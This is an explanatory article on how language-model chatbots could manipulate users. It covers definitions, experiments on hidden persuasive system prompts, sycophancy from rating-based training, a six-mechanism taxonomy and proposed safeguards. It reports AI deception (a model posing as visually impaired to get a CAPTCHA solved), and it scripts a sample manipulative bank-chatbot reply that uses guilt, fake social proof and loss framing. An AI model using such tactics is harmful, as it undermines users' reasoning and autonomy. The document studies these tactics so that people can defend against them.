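# Manipulation and persuasion by text-generating AI: how it could happen, how its harm is judged, and how to guard against it

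## What manipulation means and how a text generator can influence people

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people consult them about homework, illness, politics and money. By late 2025, 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Much of the influence chatbots have on people is harmless or useful, but some of it may be manipulation, which researchers must distinguish from ordinary persuasion before they can study it.

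### The basic terms

Suppose Ruth has £10,000 in an easy-access account and asks her bank's chatbot whether to move it into a five-year savings bond. The bond pays more interest but charges a penalty for early withdrawal. The bank would rather she bought the bond, and the bank or its chatbot could try to get her to buy it in several ways.

| Term | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Anything that changes what a person believes, feels or does | Every row below |
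| Persuasion | Influence on a belief or action that the person could in principle resist | The chatbot argues for the bond, fairly or unfairly, and Ruth can still decline |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence | The chatbot sets out both interest rates and the penalty, and asks whether Ruth will need the money within five years |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that works by getting round or weakening a person's reasoning | The chatbot writes that a caring mother would not leave her savings idle, so that guilt settles the question |
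| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief; most authors count it as one kind of manipulation | The chatbot writes that Ruth can withdraw at any time free of charge |
| Coercion | Restricting a person's options until only one is reasonable | The bank blocks Ruth's card until she signs |
| Nudging | Changing the setting in which a person chooses, with every option still open | The bank's app ticks the bond in advance, and Ruth can untick it |

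This arrangement largely follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. Under its definition, a model's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. It must work by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, or by misrepresenting information. And it must do so in a way likely to damage the independence or quality of the user's decision. The guilt-laden message to Ruth meets all three conditions but contains no false statements, so manipulation is a wider category than deception.

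Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, instead define manipulation as hidden influence that targets weaknesses in a person's decision-making. On their account, people who discover it feel "played" because they did not understand their own motives at the time. But some familiar tactics are not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that a teenager who nags for a phone does so openly. The target of a guilt trip also usually knows what the other person wants. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as a kind of trickery, others as pressure that falls short of coercion, and a few doubt that any single definition will fit.

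Nudges are hard to classify for a similar reason. Susser and colleagues say that a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps people think, but that putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it influences diners without their awareness. By the same reasoning, a pre-ticked box in Ruth's app would be suspect, but a clear table of charges would not.

Even manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose the chatbot gives Ruth five true reasons to buy the bond but leaves out the penalty. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, cite this kind of selective use of facts as a case where there is no clear dividing line. They add that people or models told to change someone's opinion will probably mix fair and unfair methods. This matters for interpreting the evidence, because many experiments give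 a model that instruction.

### How a model comes to write what it writes

Developers first train a language model on a vast quantity of text. In this stage, called pre-training, they adjust the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units in its network, until it predicts well how text continues. Some of the text is persuasive writing, so, as Jones and Bergen note, the model can learn rhetoric and emotional appeal before anyone asks it to use them.

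Post-training turns this raw predictor into an assistant. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the kinds of answers people preferred more likely. A person may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it is pleasant to read, and the preference alone does not show why.

A company that builds a product on a finished model usually adds a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. These instructions can include a sales target, though many are routine. For example, one line that Lawfare reprinted from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is about leaving out bullet points and bold type when a person asks for minimal formatting.

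OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks the instructions a model may receive. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds the product, then those of the user. OpenAI calls its own instructions "system messages" and the developer's "developer messages", though in general use "system prompt" covers both. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know these messages exist and may have different goals from the developer. If Ruth's bank used such a model, the bank's instructions would outrank hers wherever the two conflicted, within OpenAI's limits.

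### Three routes to manipulation

In the most familiar route to manipulation, the model has no contact with the victim. A fraudster asks a model for an email that looks as if it came from Ruth's bank, then sends it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a similar email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-generated profile of the recipient. The email compliments a researcher on a recent paper, proposes a collaboration, and supplies a link and a deadline. Fraudsters already used these techniques, but a model lets them research and write to each target separately with little effort. It also lets a propagandist easily produce a thousand versions of one message.

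In the second case, the chatbot does the persuading on behalf of whoever deployed it. Ruth's bank could write a system prompt that tells the chatbot to favour the bond and not disclose the preference. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the equivalent with books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one title to receive from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what would be expected by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, among those who used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the chatbot was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

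Nearly all of the difference therefore came from the instruction rather than the chat format. Only 22.3% of the people in that last group reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the model to conceal its purpose, 14.6% noticed, and the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, still well above the level of the search page. The stakes were low because people were only choosing a book, and the sponsored titles were selected at random, so nobody ended up with a worse kind of book. The experiment measures how easily a hidden instruction can redirect a choice, but not how often the model used unfair means to do it.

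In the third route, manipulation arises without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a chatbot on customers' ratings, and customers give higher ratings when it praises their plans, training will make it praise plans more often, including bad ones. This is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that reinforcement learning from human feedback "may reward models for manipulating users". Ratings are only one possible source of the problem. The makers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, designed it to maximise the number of turns in each conversation. By their own count it averaged 23, compared with nine for text messages between people. Rewarding a system for keeping people talking could lead it to make leaving difficult.

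*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes a case of persuasion that nobody seems to have wanted. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, assigned to check whether the language model LaMDA used discriminatory language, became convinced through his conversations with it that it was sentient. Google had not built LaMDA to convince him of that, and people disagree about whether influence that no person intends should be called manipulation.

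Safety researchers often sort such dangers into misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and misalignment, where harm arises without the user intending it. The fraudster's email is a clear case of misuse, and the flattering chatbot of misalignment. The bank's chatbot is harder to classify because the user is the target and the intention comes from a company she cannot see.

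### What differs from older propaganda and advertising

Susser and colleagues contrast old advertisements, which wait passively for someone to pass, with websites and apps that change in response to what they record about each visitor. Language models go further because they can write something new for each reader as well as select from existing material. If a user mentions that her father once lost money in a bank failure, the model can emphasize safety in its next reply. El-Sayed and colleagues list this real-time adjustment first among their reasons for thinking that the risk has changed. Burtell and Woodside compare personalized advertising by chatbots with celebrity endorsements. A company cannot film a separate endorsement for every customer, but a chatbot that plays a romantic partner can suggest a restaurant that has paid for the mention when a user asks what to have for dinner.

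Another difference is that a model can move someone over weeks of conversation, in steps too small to notice. There is less evidence on these slow effects than on single conversations. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a month-long experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute with 3,500 people. Participants came to seek an AI's company more while enjoying it less. This finding concerns attachment and does not establish that beliefs drift in the same way.

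A skilled salesman also adapts to the customer and may build a relationship with her over years, but he sees one customer at a time, and a manager or colleague may overhear him. A chatbot can hold a great many private conversations at once, each worded differently, and no human reviews most of them. El-Sayed and colleagues treat this lack of review as grounds for precaution. Salvi and colleagues point out that it is hard for outsiders to establish what a chatbot was trying to sell without the company's instructions and logs.

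### How researchers measure an effect

Gausen defines AI influence as a system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This is hard to measure because nobody can make the same decision both with and without the chatbot. Researchers get round this by recruiting many people and randomly assigning some to use the chatbot and others to a control group that does something else. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in their results that is larger than chance would explain is evidence that the chatbot caused it. Gausen calls such randomised controlled trials the gold standard, since tests of a model's text alone cannot measure its effect on readers.

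One trial came close to Ruth's situation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, asked participants to divide a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a riskier one. Some then discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose system prompt directed it to push one of the funds. The control group turned over cards printed with arguments that also favoured one fund. Everyone then divided the money again. The comparison therefore measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided printed text. The gap might have been larger if the control group had read nothing.

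Studies report such gaps in two main ways. The simpler is the percentage-point difference, which is one share minus another. In the book experiment, the difference was 61.2% minus 22.4%, or 38.8 points. Many studies of political opinion instead use percentage points to report the average change on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement. A ten-point shift on this scale might mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

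The other common measure is the odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who changed their minds divided by the number who did not. If 40 of 100 people change their minds after talking with a chatbot, against 25 of 100 in the control group, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, in the first group and 25 to 75, or 0.33, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that the chatbot did worse than the control. In one of the health tasks that Akbulut and colleagues ran, for example, a chatbot with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's views less often than the cards did.

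An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds doubled, not the number of people who changed their minds. In the worked example, that number rose from 25 to 40, which is 1.6 times as many, or 15 percentage points. The odds ratio would also be about 2 if the chatbot had moved 2 people in 100 and the control 1 in 100, a difference of one percentage point. When the outcome is common, the odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the shares. The book result works out at an odds ratio of roughly 5.5, although the share of people choosing a sponsored title slightly less than tripled. Readers therefore need the underlying shares as well as the odds ratio. They also need the confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes 1, the study has not ruled out that the chatbot made no difference.

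None of these figures distinguishes manipulation from honest argument, because someone who moves money after reading a sound explanation counts the same as someone who moves it out of guilt. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". They count manipulative cues in the model's messages separately, so that they can examine harm in how a person is influenced apart from harm in what she ends up believing or doing.

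## The view that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning

Suppose Ruth buys a five-year bond because a bank's chatbot made her feel guilty. She never needs the money early, and she earns more interest than her old account would have paid. On one influential view, the bank still wronged her because it bypassed her reasoning to get the decision it wanted. Philosophers developed this view for advertising and medicine, and researchers have since adapted it to classify what language models write.

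### Why the method matters when the result is good

Susser and colleagues call an influence hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. They object to such influence on grounds of autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices that are her own. Ruth can weigh an influence she knows about. If she knows that the bank earns more from the bond, for example, she can discount its advice. If she doesn't, the influence shapes her decision without entering her reasoning. She may then pursue a goal she never chose, or act for reasons she would reject if she were aware of them.

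People who cannot think their choices through also tend to lose money, but Susser and colleagues treat such losses as symptoms of the deeper harm. They argue that even well-meant manipulation is harmful. Someone who has fought a bad habit all her life and wakes to find it gone would be glad, but she might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Similarly, a manipulator who secretly gets people to exercise leaves them healthier but unable to explain their own behaviour. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better.

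People who hold this view accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm, for instance when manipulating someone is the only way to save her life, but they expect such cases to be rare. They also worry that widespread manipulation would damage democracy, since elections are worth holding because they record decisions that voters made for themselves.

In one of their examples, whether an advertisement is manipulative depends on who sees it and when. A psychiatrist's advertisement on a health website, seen by people looking for treatment, is unlikely to manipulate anyone. The same advertisement, with the same wording, becomes manipulative if a company shows it only to people it suspects of depression, at the hours when it expects them to feel worst. Likewise, it may be impossible to judge from a transcript whether a chatbot manipulated a user without knowing what the company knew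 about that user.

Susser and colleagues suspect that when the target of a guilt trip sees through it, the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of influence, allowing for both open and hidden tactics. Reason-bypassing influence uses defaults, framing or subconscious cues to affect a person without engaging her reasoning, and often without her noticing. Reason-countering influence works against her reasoning by stirring up emotion or desire or by applying social pressure, and she is often well aware of it.

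Social pressure can work whether or not people are aware of why it affects them. Someone who hears that 86% of people wear seat belts may put hers on without thinking about why. An employee whose boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers knows why he feels uncomfortable without one.

Blumenthal-Barby, writing about doctors and health agencies, wanted to drop the word "manipulation" because bioethicists had stretched it to cover a professor who offers students extra credit for attending a lecture. The proposed replacement, "nonargumentative influence", is morally neutral. On this account, whether such influence undermines autonomy depends on whether it blocks or burdens the person's options, whether they know that someone is influencing them and how, what they think of it or would think if they knew, and what they can reasonably expect from the relationship. El-Sayed and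 colleagues borrow the distinction between bypassing and countering reasoning but present both as kinds of manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby's work supports them less than it may seem to, because she expressly denies that bypassing someone's reasoning always violates their autonomy.

### What autonomy consists of

Susser and colleagues give autonomy two conditions. The first, competency, is having the mental, emotional and social abilities to think a choice through and act on it. The second, authenticity, is being able to recognise one's values and goals as one's own when reflecting on them. A countdown clock beside an offer interferes with competency by hurrying the person deciding.

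Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, draws a different distinction, between authenticity and agency, in response to official guidelines that all promised to protect autonomy but used the word in different senses. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside influences. Agency means that she can act on them and has meaningful options to choose from. The guilt-laden message threatens Ruth's authenticity. If the bank blocked her card until she signed, she would lose agency, though her beliefs would not change.

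Prunkl counts manipulation and deception among the threats to authenticity, along with the slow adjustment of people's tastes to whatever a recommendation system offers them. The threats to agency include biased algorithms that keep patients from health care, surveillance that restricts basic freedoms, and the loss of decision-making skill as people hand more choices to machines. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. For example, rules against fraudulent political advertising do not give passengers in a driverless car any control over the car.

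To tell whether a decision is authentic, Prunkl uses the philosopher John Christman's test of whether the person would feel alienated from the decision if she reflected on it critically. Researchers who apply this test cannot rely only on behaviour, such as how many people picked a sponsored book. They also have to give users a chance to reflect and then ask whether they stand by their decisions.

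The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), of which Prunkl was a lead writer, treats manipulation and autonomy in separate sections. It puts "Influence and manipulation" among the malicious uses of AI, beside cyberattacks, and "Risks to human autonomy" among the systemic risks, beside effects on jobs. This makes sense if autonomy is broader than freedom from manipulation, as in Prunkl's division, where people can lose autonomy without a manipulator. But malicious use is an odd heading for manipulation by a chatbot that flatters its users when nobody designed it to manipulate them.

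### Judging the method separately from the result

El-Sayed and colleagues draw on these ideas in their three conditions for manipulative output. The first is that the output is likely to change what users do, believe or prefer, and it is the only one that rational persuasion also meets. The other two concern the method and the damage it is likely to do to the user's decision-making. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert, but neither word appears in the three conditions. Someone applying them to a chatbot's message has to judge the message's likely effect on a reader's thinking, regardless of anyone's intent.

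Process harm is the damage that the method of influence itself does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, and on this account only manipulation causes it. Outcome harm is the harm that follows from what the person comes to believe or do, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, a chatbot might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues sort outcome harms into eight kinds: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy. Harm to autonomy can therefore be either a process harm or an outcome harm. A manipulative message harms autonomy immediately, while a user who relies on a chatbot for decisions about jobs and partners may later lose the skill or inclination to make them herself.

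Honest content alone does not make persuasion rational. If the chatbot answered Ruth in technical terms she could not follow, El-Sayed and colleagues would call this "manipulation masked as rational persuasion", even if the argument were sound.

AI companies have mostly concentrated on outcomes, for example by banning text that encourages self-harm. That works when the danger is obvious. But advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, and the company may not know which of them is asking. El-Sayed and colleagues give five reasons for paying attention to process as well:

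- **The nature of the interaction.** Real-time adjustment and long conversations make the process of persuasion more effective and harder to notice.
- **Consensus.** People agree more widely that manipulation is harmful than they do about many of its possible results.
- **Tractability.** Developers can work on what a model writes, while a bad outcome usually has many other causes.
- **Double impact.** Someone whose judgment has suffered is more likely to choose badly, so preventing manipulation should prevent some bad outcomes too.
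- **Neglectedness.** Companies have done less about process, so there is more left to do.

The appeal to consensus is weaker than it looks because people may agree that manipulation is wrong and still disagree about whether a particular default or emotional appeal is manipulative, as the long argument over nudges shows. The claim of a double impact is plausible, but El-Sayed and colleagues based it on reasoning about how people decide and did not measure it.

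### Six ways a model can persuade

El-Sayed and colleagues next ask which psychological mechanisms make a model persuasive and which of its features trigger them. They compiled their list from published research and workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, neuroscience and economics, and offer it as a starting point. The last column of the table gives their ranking by risk of process harm. Some of the examples are theirs and others are invented.

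| Mechanism | Model features that feed it | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable answers whatever the context; realistic synthetic content without a label; false identity; false expertise | A model claimed to be a visually impaired person so that a worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Social pressure; stirring up fear or guilt; gaslighting, which makes people doubt their grasp of reality; setting groups against each other; scapegoating; threats; empty promises | A chatbot selling alarms describes one burglary as a crime wave | Higher |
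| Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a machine | "I" and "me"; a human name or role; simulated feelings; tone of voice; for avatars and robots, also appearance, gaze, facial expression, touch and gesture | A chatbot named Emma writes that it is sad to see the user go | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness; claims to share the user's interests; mirroring; praise; sycophancy; remarks about the relationship | A companion chatbot writes that it could not cope without the user | Intermediate |
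| Altered choice environment | A first figure that anchors later judgments; defaults; decoy options; framing as gain or loss; leaving out relevant facts | A chatbot gives a treatment's survival rate and not its death rate | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering earlier messages; using identifying details; adapting to preferences, views, personality or mood | A chatbot mentions a train's speed to a traveller in a hurry and its low emissions to one who worries about the climate | Lower |

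The ranking reflects how likely each mechanism is to damage someone's decision-making, not how bad the result might be. Deception and manipulative strategies rank highest because El-Sayed and colleagues hold that they bypass or wear down a person's reasoning. The three mechanisms in the middle can serve both honest and dishonest persuasion. People listen more readily to someone they trust, whether the argument is good or bad, and anyone who presents information has to put it in some order.

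Trust and rapport still carry some risk. El-Sayed and colleagues take it as settled that AI systems have no mental states, emotions or bonds with people. They therefore argue that a chatbot that seems to care about its user always risks deceiving her, even if its advice is good.

Personalisation ranks lowest because choosing the reasons that matter to a particular person does not weaken her ability to assess them. It may even be part of arguing responsibly. A chatbot that recommends a break from work to someone with a history of burnout ought to mention the burnout. Honest personalised advice can still have bad results, as when a traveller takes a private jet after learning how much time it would save her. More importantly, personalisation can strengthen the other mechanisms. For example, a system that has detected a user's anxiety can send her frightening messages that exploit it.

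Susser and colleagues are much more suspicious of personalisation. They recommend treating personalised services with care, if not scepticism, because a company can use the same data to find the most relevant argument and to find a person's weak points. The disagreement is smaller than the ranking suggests, because El-Sayed and colleagues rate each mechanism by itself and add that the actual risk probably depends on which features a model combines. They also call the ordering "not an exact science" and invite others to contest it. The low rank for personalisation is therefore not evidence that a personalised chatbot is safe.

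Much of the research behind the list is about how people influence one another, or about older computers and robots. The finding that flattery can improve people's opinion of a computer, for example, dates from 1997. The features also differ in their effects, since guilt tends to make people comply, while anger sometimes makes them argue back. The list is best read as a set of tactics that might work. Akbulut and colleagues examined some of them in the 2026 experiment they built on this framework.

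### One reply, sentence by sentence

Suppose Ruth tells the bank's chatbot that she is saving for a new roof and that her father once lost money when his bank failed. She asks whether to move her £10,000 into the bond. Her present account pays 2% a year and the bond pays 4.5%, with a penalty for early withdrawal. Deposit insurance covers both. The chatbot replies in six sentences.

| Sentence | Mechanism | Assessment |
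|---|---|---|
| "I'm so glad you asked, Ruth, because I worry about customers like you." | Anthropomorphism; trust and rapport | The sentence simulates concern and offers no reason to buy. If Ruth believes that the chatbot worries about her, it also deceives her, on El-Sayed and colleagues' assumptions. |
| "The bond pays 4.5% a year, and your account pays 2%." | None of concern | This is rational persuasion by relevant and accurate facts. |
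| "After what happened to your father, you'll be relieved that insurance covers every penny in the bond." | Personalisation; altered choice environment | The fact is true and matters to Ruth. But the insurance covers her present account too, so it is no reason to move the money. |
| "Most people in your position have already switched." | Manipulative strategies (social pressure) | If the bank has no figures to support this, it is deception as well. If it is true, it may be weak evidence that the bond suits people like her. |
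| "Every year you wait, you lose £250." | Altered choice environment (framing) | The arithmetic is right, but the sentence presents interest she has not earned as money taken from her. People tend to feel losses more keenly than equal gains. |
| "Shall I open it now, or would this evening suit you better?" | Altered choice environment | Both of the options on offer end with Ruth buying the bond. |

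The most serious fault is an omission. The reply never mentions the penalty, although Ruth has just said that she is saving for a roof and may need the money before five years are up. El-Sayed and colleagues call this cherry-picking and class it under the altered choice environment. To notice it, an assessor has to know the terms of the bond and read the reply as a whole. The omission also shows that the risk ranking is rough. As cherry-picking, it carries only an intermediate risk, but if it leads Ruth to believe that she can withdraw freely, it should be ranked with deception, the highest risk.

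The reply meets all three conditions for manipulative output. It is likely to change what Ruth does, it exploits her dislike of losses and her wish to fit in, and it leaves her less able to judge whether the bond suits her. She suffers the process harm even if the roof holds for five years and she profits from the bond. If the chatbot had explained everything fairly and the roof had then collapsed, she would have suffered only an outcome harm.

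### What defenders of the view recommend

If manipulation is wrong because of its method, it makes sense for safeguards to target the method, before anyone knows how a decision turned out. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend safeguards to the companies that build and deploy models, and researchers have since tested several of these recommendations. One is for developers to measure how and when a model persuades, first in automated tests and then with human volunteers. In one existing test, OpenAI's *Make Me Say*, a model must get another model, which plays a human, to say a codeword without making it suspicious. Developers can also have testers try to provoke a particular tactic, such as gaslighting, and give users a way to report manipulation after release.

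Other recommendations are to change or filter what the model writes. A developer can instruct the model to avoid specific manipulative tactics, or train a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to recognise them. Jigsaw, which develops software for detecting abusive comments, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and attempts to set groups against each other. A company could use such a classifier to block messages, or to penalise them during reinforcement learning. When manipulation is too subtle for human raters to spot, other AI systems could help by criticising the model's answers. El-Sayed and colleagues also recommend interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, partly because it doesn't have to rely on the judgment of people who have just read the manipulative text.

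Susser and colleagues would restrict digital surveillance, because manipulators need detailed profiles to find people's weaknesses, and they do not think personalisation is enough to justify collecting more data. They also want people to understand the influences on them. In their view, a notice that manipulation may be taking place is insufficient, because people need to know who is trying to influence them, by what strategy and why.

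Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, bases the protection of autonomy on rights to freedom of thought, freedom of expression and privacy. Cheong argues that freedom of thought matters especially with chatbots because people use them to think out loud, and the reply can shape an idea before it is fully formed. Cheong also proposes review boards for AI, modelled on those that vet academic research on human subjects, and professional ethics rules for developers like those for doctors and lawyers.

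A more ambitious proposal is to train models to preserve autonomy. Jones and Bergen describe a model that would help people reach conclusions they would endorse as their own after reflection. In their view, if the training succeeded, a more persuasive model would only become better at helping people decide as they would have wanted to. This training would also avoid the problems of rewarding whatever holds people's attention, which has led people to use social media for longer than they would like.

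Developers would need to know what users want on reflection. They could ask about users' goals at the start and put the answers in the system prompt, or survey users later. Jones and Bergen also suggest delaying users' ratings. For example, a model might recommend one of three articles, and the user would rate the recommendation only after reading all three. In an experiment Jones and Bergen cite, Khambatta and colleagues trained article recommendations on either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones. People engaged less with the recommendations based on their ideal preferences, but felt they had spent their time better.

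### Objections and replies

A common objection is that the view separates reason from emotion, while ordinary persuasion mixes them. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that such mixtures are common, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence but also shames a client about her body. They do not treat emotion as opposed to reason, however, and Susser and colleagues count emotions and convictions as part of deliberation. Fear is a reasonable response to a real danger, so a doctor who frightens a patient with accurate facts about smoking may be helping her to think. On this reply, an emotional appeal is suspect when the emotion has little to do with the merits of the choice, as with Ruth's guilt about being a careless mother. The coach's shaming is still manipulative even though the medical evidence is good.

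The view may also seem to expect too much deliberation, since people do things like buy the same bread every week without reflecting on their values. Susser and colleagues answer that autonomy requires only that people could in principle reflect on their motives and endorse them, not that they do so every time.

A related difficulty is that mental shortcuts are often sensible. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that intuition and simple rules drawn from experience can beat complex analysis when the future is uncertain. If Ruth asks what other savers have done, she is using a shortcut, and perhaps a good one. A definition that condemned every appeal to a shortcut would condemn much useful advice. The third condition avoids this by requiring that the message also be likely to damage her decision-making. "Most people in your position have switched" can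 help Ruth if it is true and those people have similar needs, but it misleads her if it is invented, so nobody can classify the sentence from its wording alone.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, challenge the link between manipulation and loss of autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people free themselves from social expectations by reminding them of their goals and prompting them to question their habits. A user named Cordula drops several old friends, starts training for a triathlon and fully endorses the change. She seems autonomous, yet Klenk and Hancock think the app has also manipulated her, because it has gained an overpowering influence on her life. They add that one can always ask what led a person to endorse her choice, and then what led her to accept those grounds, and that manipulation could have entered at any step. They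 conclude that researchers must show by experiment that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy, rather than infer it from the definition of manipulation.

Defenders can reply that the example depends on a disputed intuition. Cordula knows what the app is for, and it works by inviting her to reflect, so it may not be manipulating her on Susser and colleagues' account. The demand for evidence is harder to dismiss. El-Sayed and colleagues partly meet it by making likely damage to decision-making a separate condition that an assessor must establish in each case. But that still requires evidence of how particular messages affect people's thinking, which a list of tactics does not provide.

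Jones and Bergen themselves raise an objection to the proposal to train models on what people would want after reflection. Information about such preferences is scarce and unreliable, so a model would often have to guess. If it predicted people's long-term good poorly, it might press them to do things they do not want to do. Suppose Ruth has told a chatbot that she wants to save money, and now asks it to help her book a holiday. A model trained to serve her deeper goals might talk her out of the holiday, overriding the autonomy that its training was meant to protect.

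The argument against well-meant manipulation partly answers this. If secretly steering people towards their own goals still harms them, then even a good guess about Ruth's goals does not justify every way of serving them. The chatbot may remind her about the roof and ask whether she still wants to go, but it should not make her feel guilty or hide the cheap flights. Delayed ratings would also help, since they replace some of the guessing with Ruth's own later opinion. But Jones and Bergen point out that a model may change the preferences people use to judge it. If the chatbot had praised thrift for months, Ruth might well thank it for talking her out of the holiday, and her thanks would not show whether the preference was her own.

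## The view that a system can manipulate without intending to

Suppose Ruth asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to put her £10,000 into a friend's café. The company that makes the chatbot trained it on users' ratings, which made it sycophantic. It calls the café an inspired choice and Ruth a natural businesswoman, and she invests. Nobody at the company wanted this. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the chatbot manipulated Ruth only if someone, or something, meant to exploit her weakness for praise.

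### Why intention matters, and why it is hard to find

A good reason to require intention is to avoid counting innocent influence as manipulation. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) describes a woman named Alice who scrolls through photographs of her friends' parties until her own life seems dull. Her friend Brandon, unaware of her mood, then invites her to a concert. Alice is in no state to decide well, but Brandon has not manipulated her. A definition that covered every influence on a person with impaired judgment would count his invitation as manipulation.

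In another version, Alice instead sees an advertisement for concert tickets, which a social media algorithm shows her because people like her tend to buy tickets after looking at party photographs in the evening. This seems worse than Brandon's message, but Graff finds nobody who clearly has the required intention. Philosophers dispute whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend, and companies control their public statements too tightly for those statements to be good evidence of intent. Each employee may honestly deny having foreseen the result. The algorithm is the remaining candidate, but the claim that software has intentions is highly contested.

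Intent is also hard to establish when a language model writes the message. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, points out that a political campaign could use a model to send individual messages to voters, some of them misleading, without any of the staff knowing. Even if everyone agreed that models had mental states, it would be hard to tell what a particular model believed or wanted. People can interpret one another through introspection and thousands of years of shared experience, but neither helps much with a neural network.

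### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to describe manipulation that no designer intended. They found that existing definitions draw on four ideas and examined how researchers might measure each.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. In Ruth's case, one arrow would run from the chatbot's reply to her mood and another from her mood to her rating. These arrows form a path from decision to reward through her mood, so the system has an incentive to influence her mood. If an accountant rated the advice instead, that path would disappear,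 though a new one might run through the accountant's mood.

It is often unclear how to draw such a diagram, for instance how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had applied the method to language models. A system with an incentive to manipulate may also not act on it, since training may have been too short for the system to discover the behaviour. And a model can pick up manipulative habits from its pre-training text without being rewarded for them.

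Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. By one test they cite, a system intended an action if it had alternatives and expected none of them to serve its objective better. Another approach is to change the consequences of the behaviour and see whether the system adapts. For example, a developer might retrain the chatbot with raters who dislike praise. If it switched to whatever those raters liked, the earlier praise would look like a means of getting high ratings.

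The first test requires knowing what the model predicts and values, which developers cannot simply read from its weights. Researchers also disagree about how much evidence of planning is enough. But leaving intent out has a drawback too, because systems sometimes try actions at random during training, and a single harmful reply produced that way would count as manipulation even if the system never repeated it. Financial regulators are also divided, requiring intent for market manipulation in the United States but not in Britain.

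**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and assents to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows and does not assent is being coerced. This seems to overlook some cases. Ruth might know that the chatbot flatters her, dislike it, and be swayed anyway. She has not assented, but nobody has coerced her either, because all her options remain open.

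Covertness is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask users whether they noticed an influence, but the question may prompt them to say yes. Users may also misunderstand the system, as its own engineers sometimes do. Researchers could instead test how well users can predict the system's behaviour, but they would still have to decide what must be hidden for an influence to count as covert: that a machine is involved, how the company trained it, or which tactic it is using.

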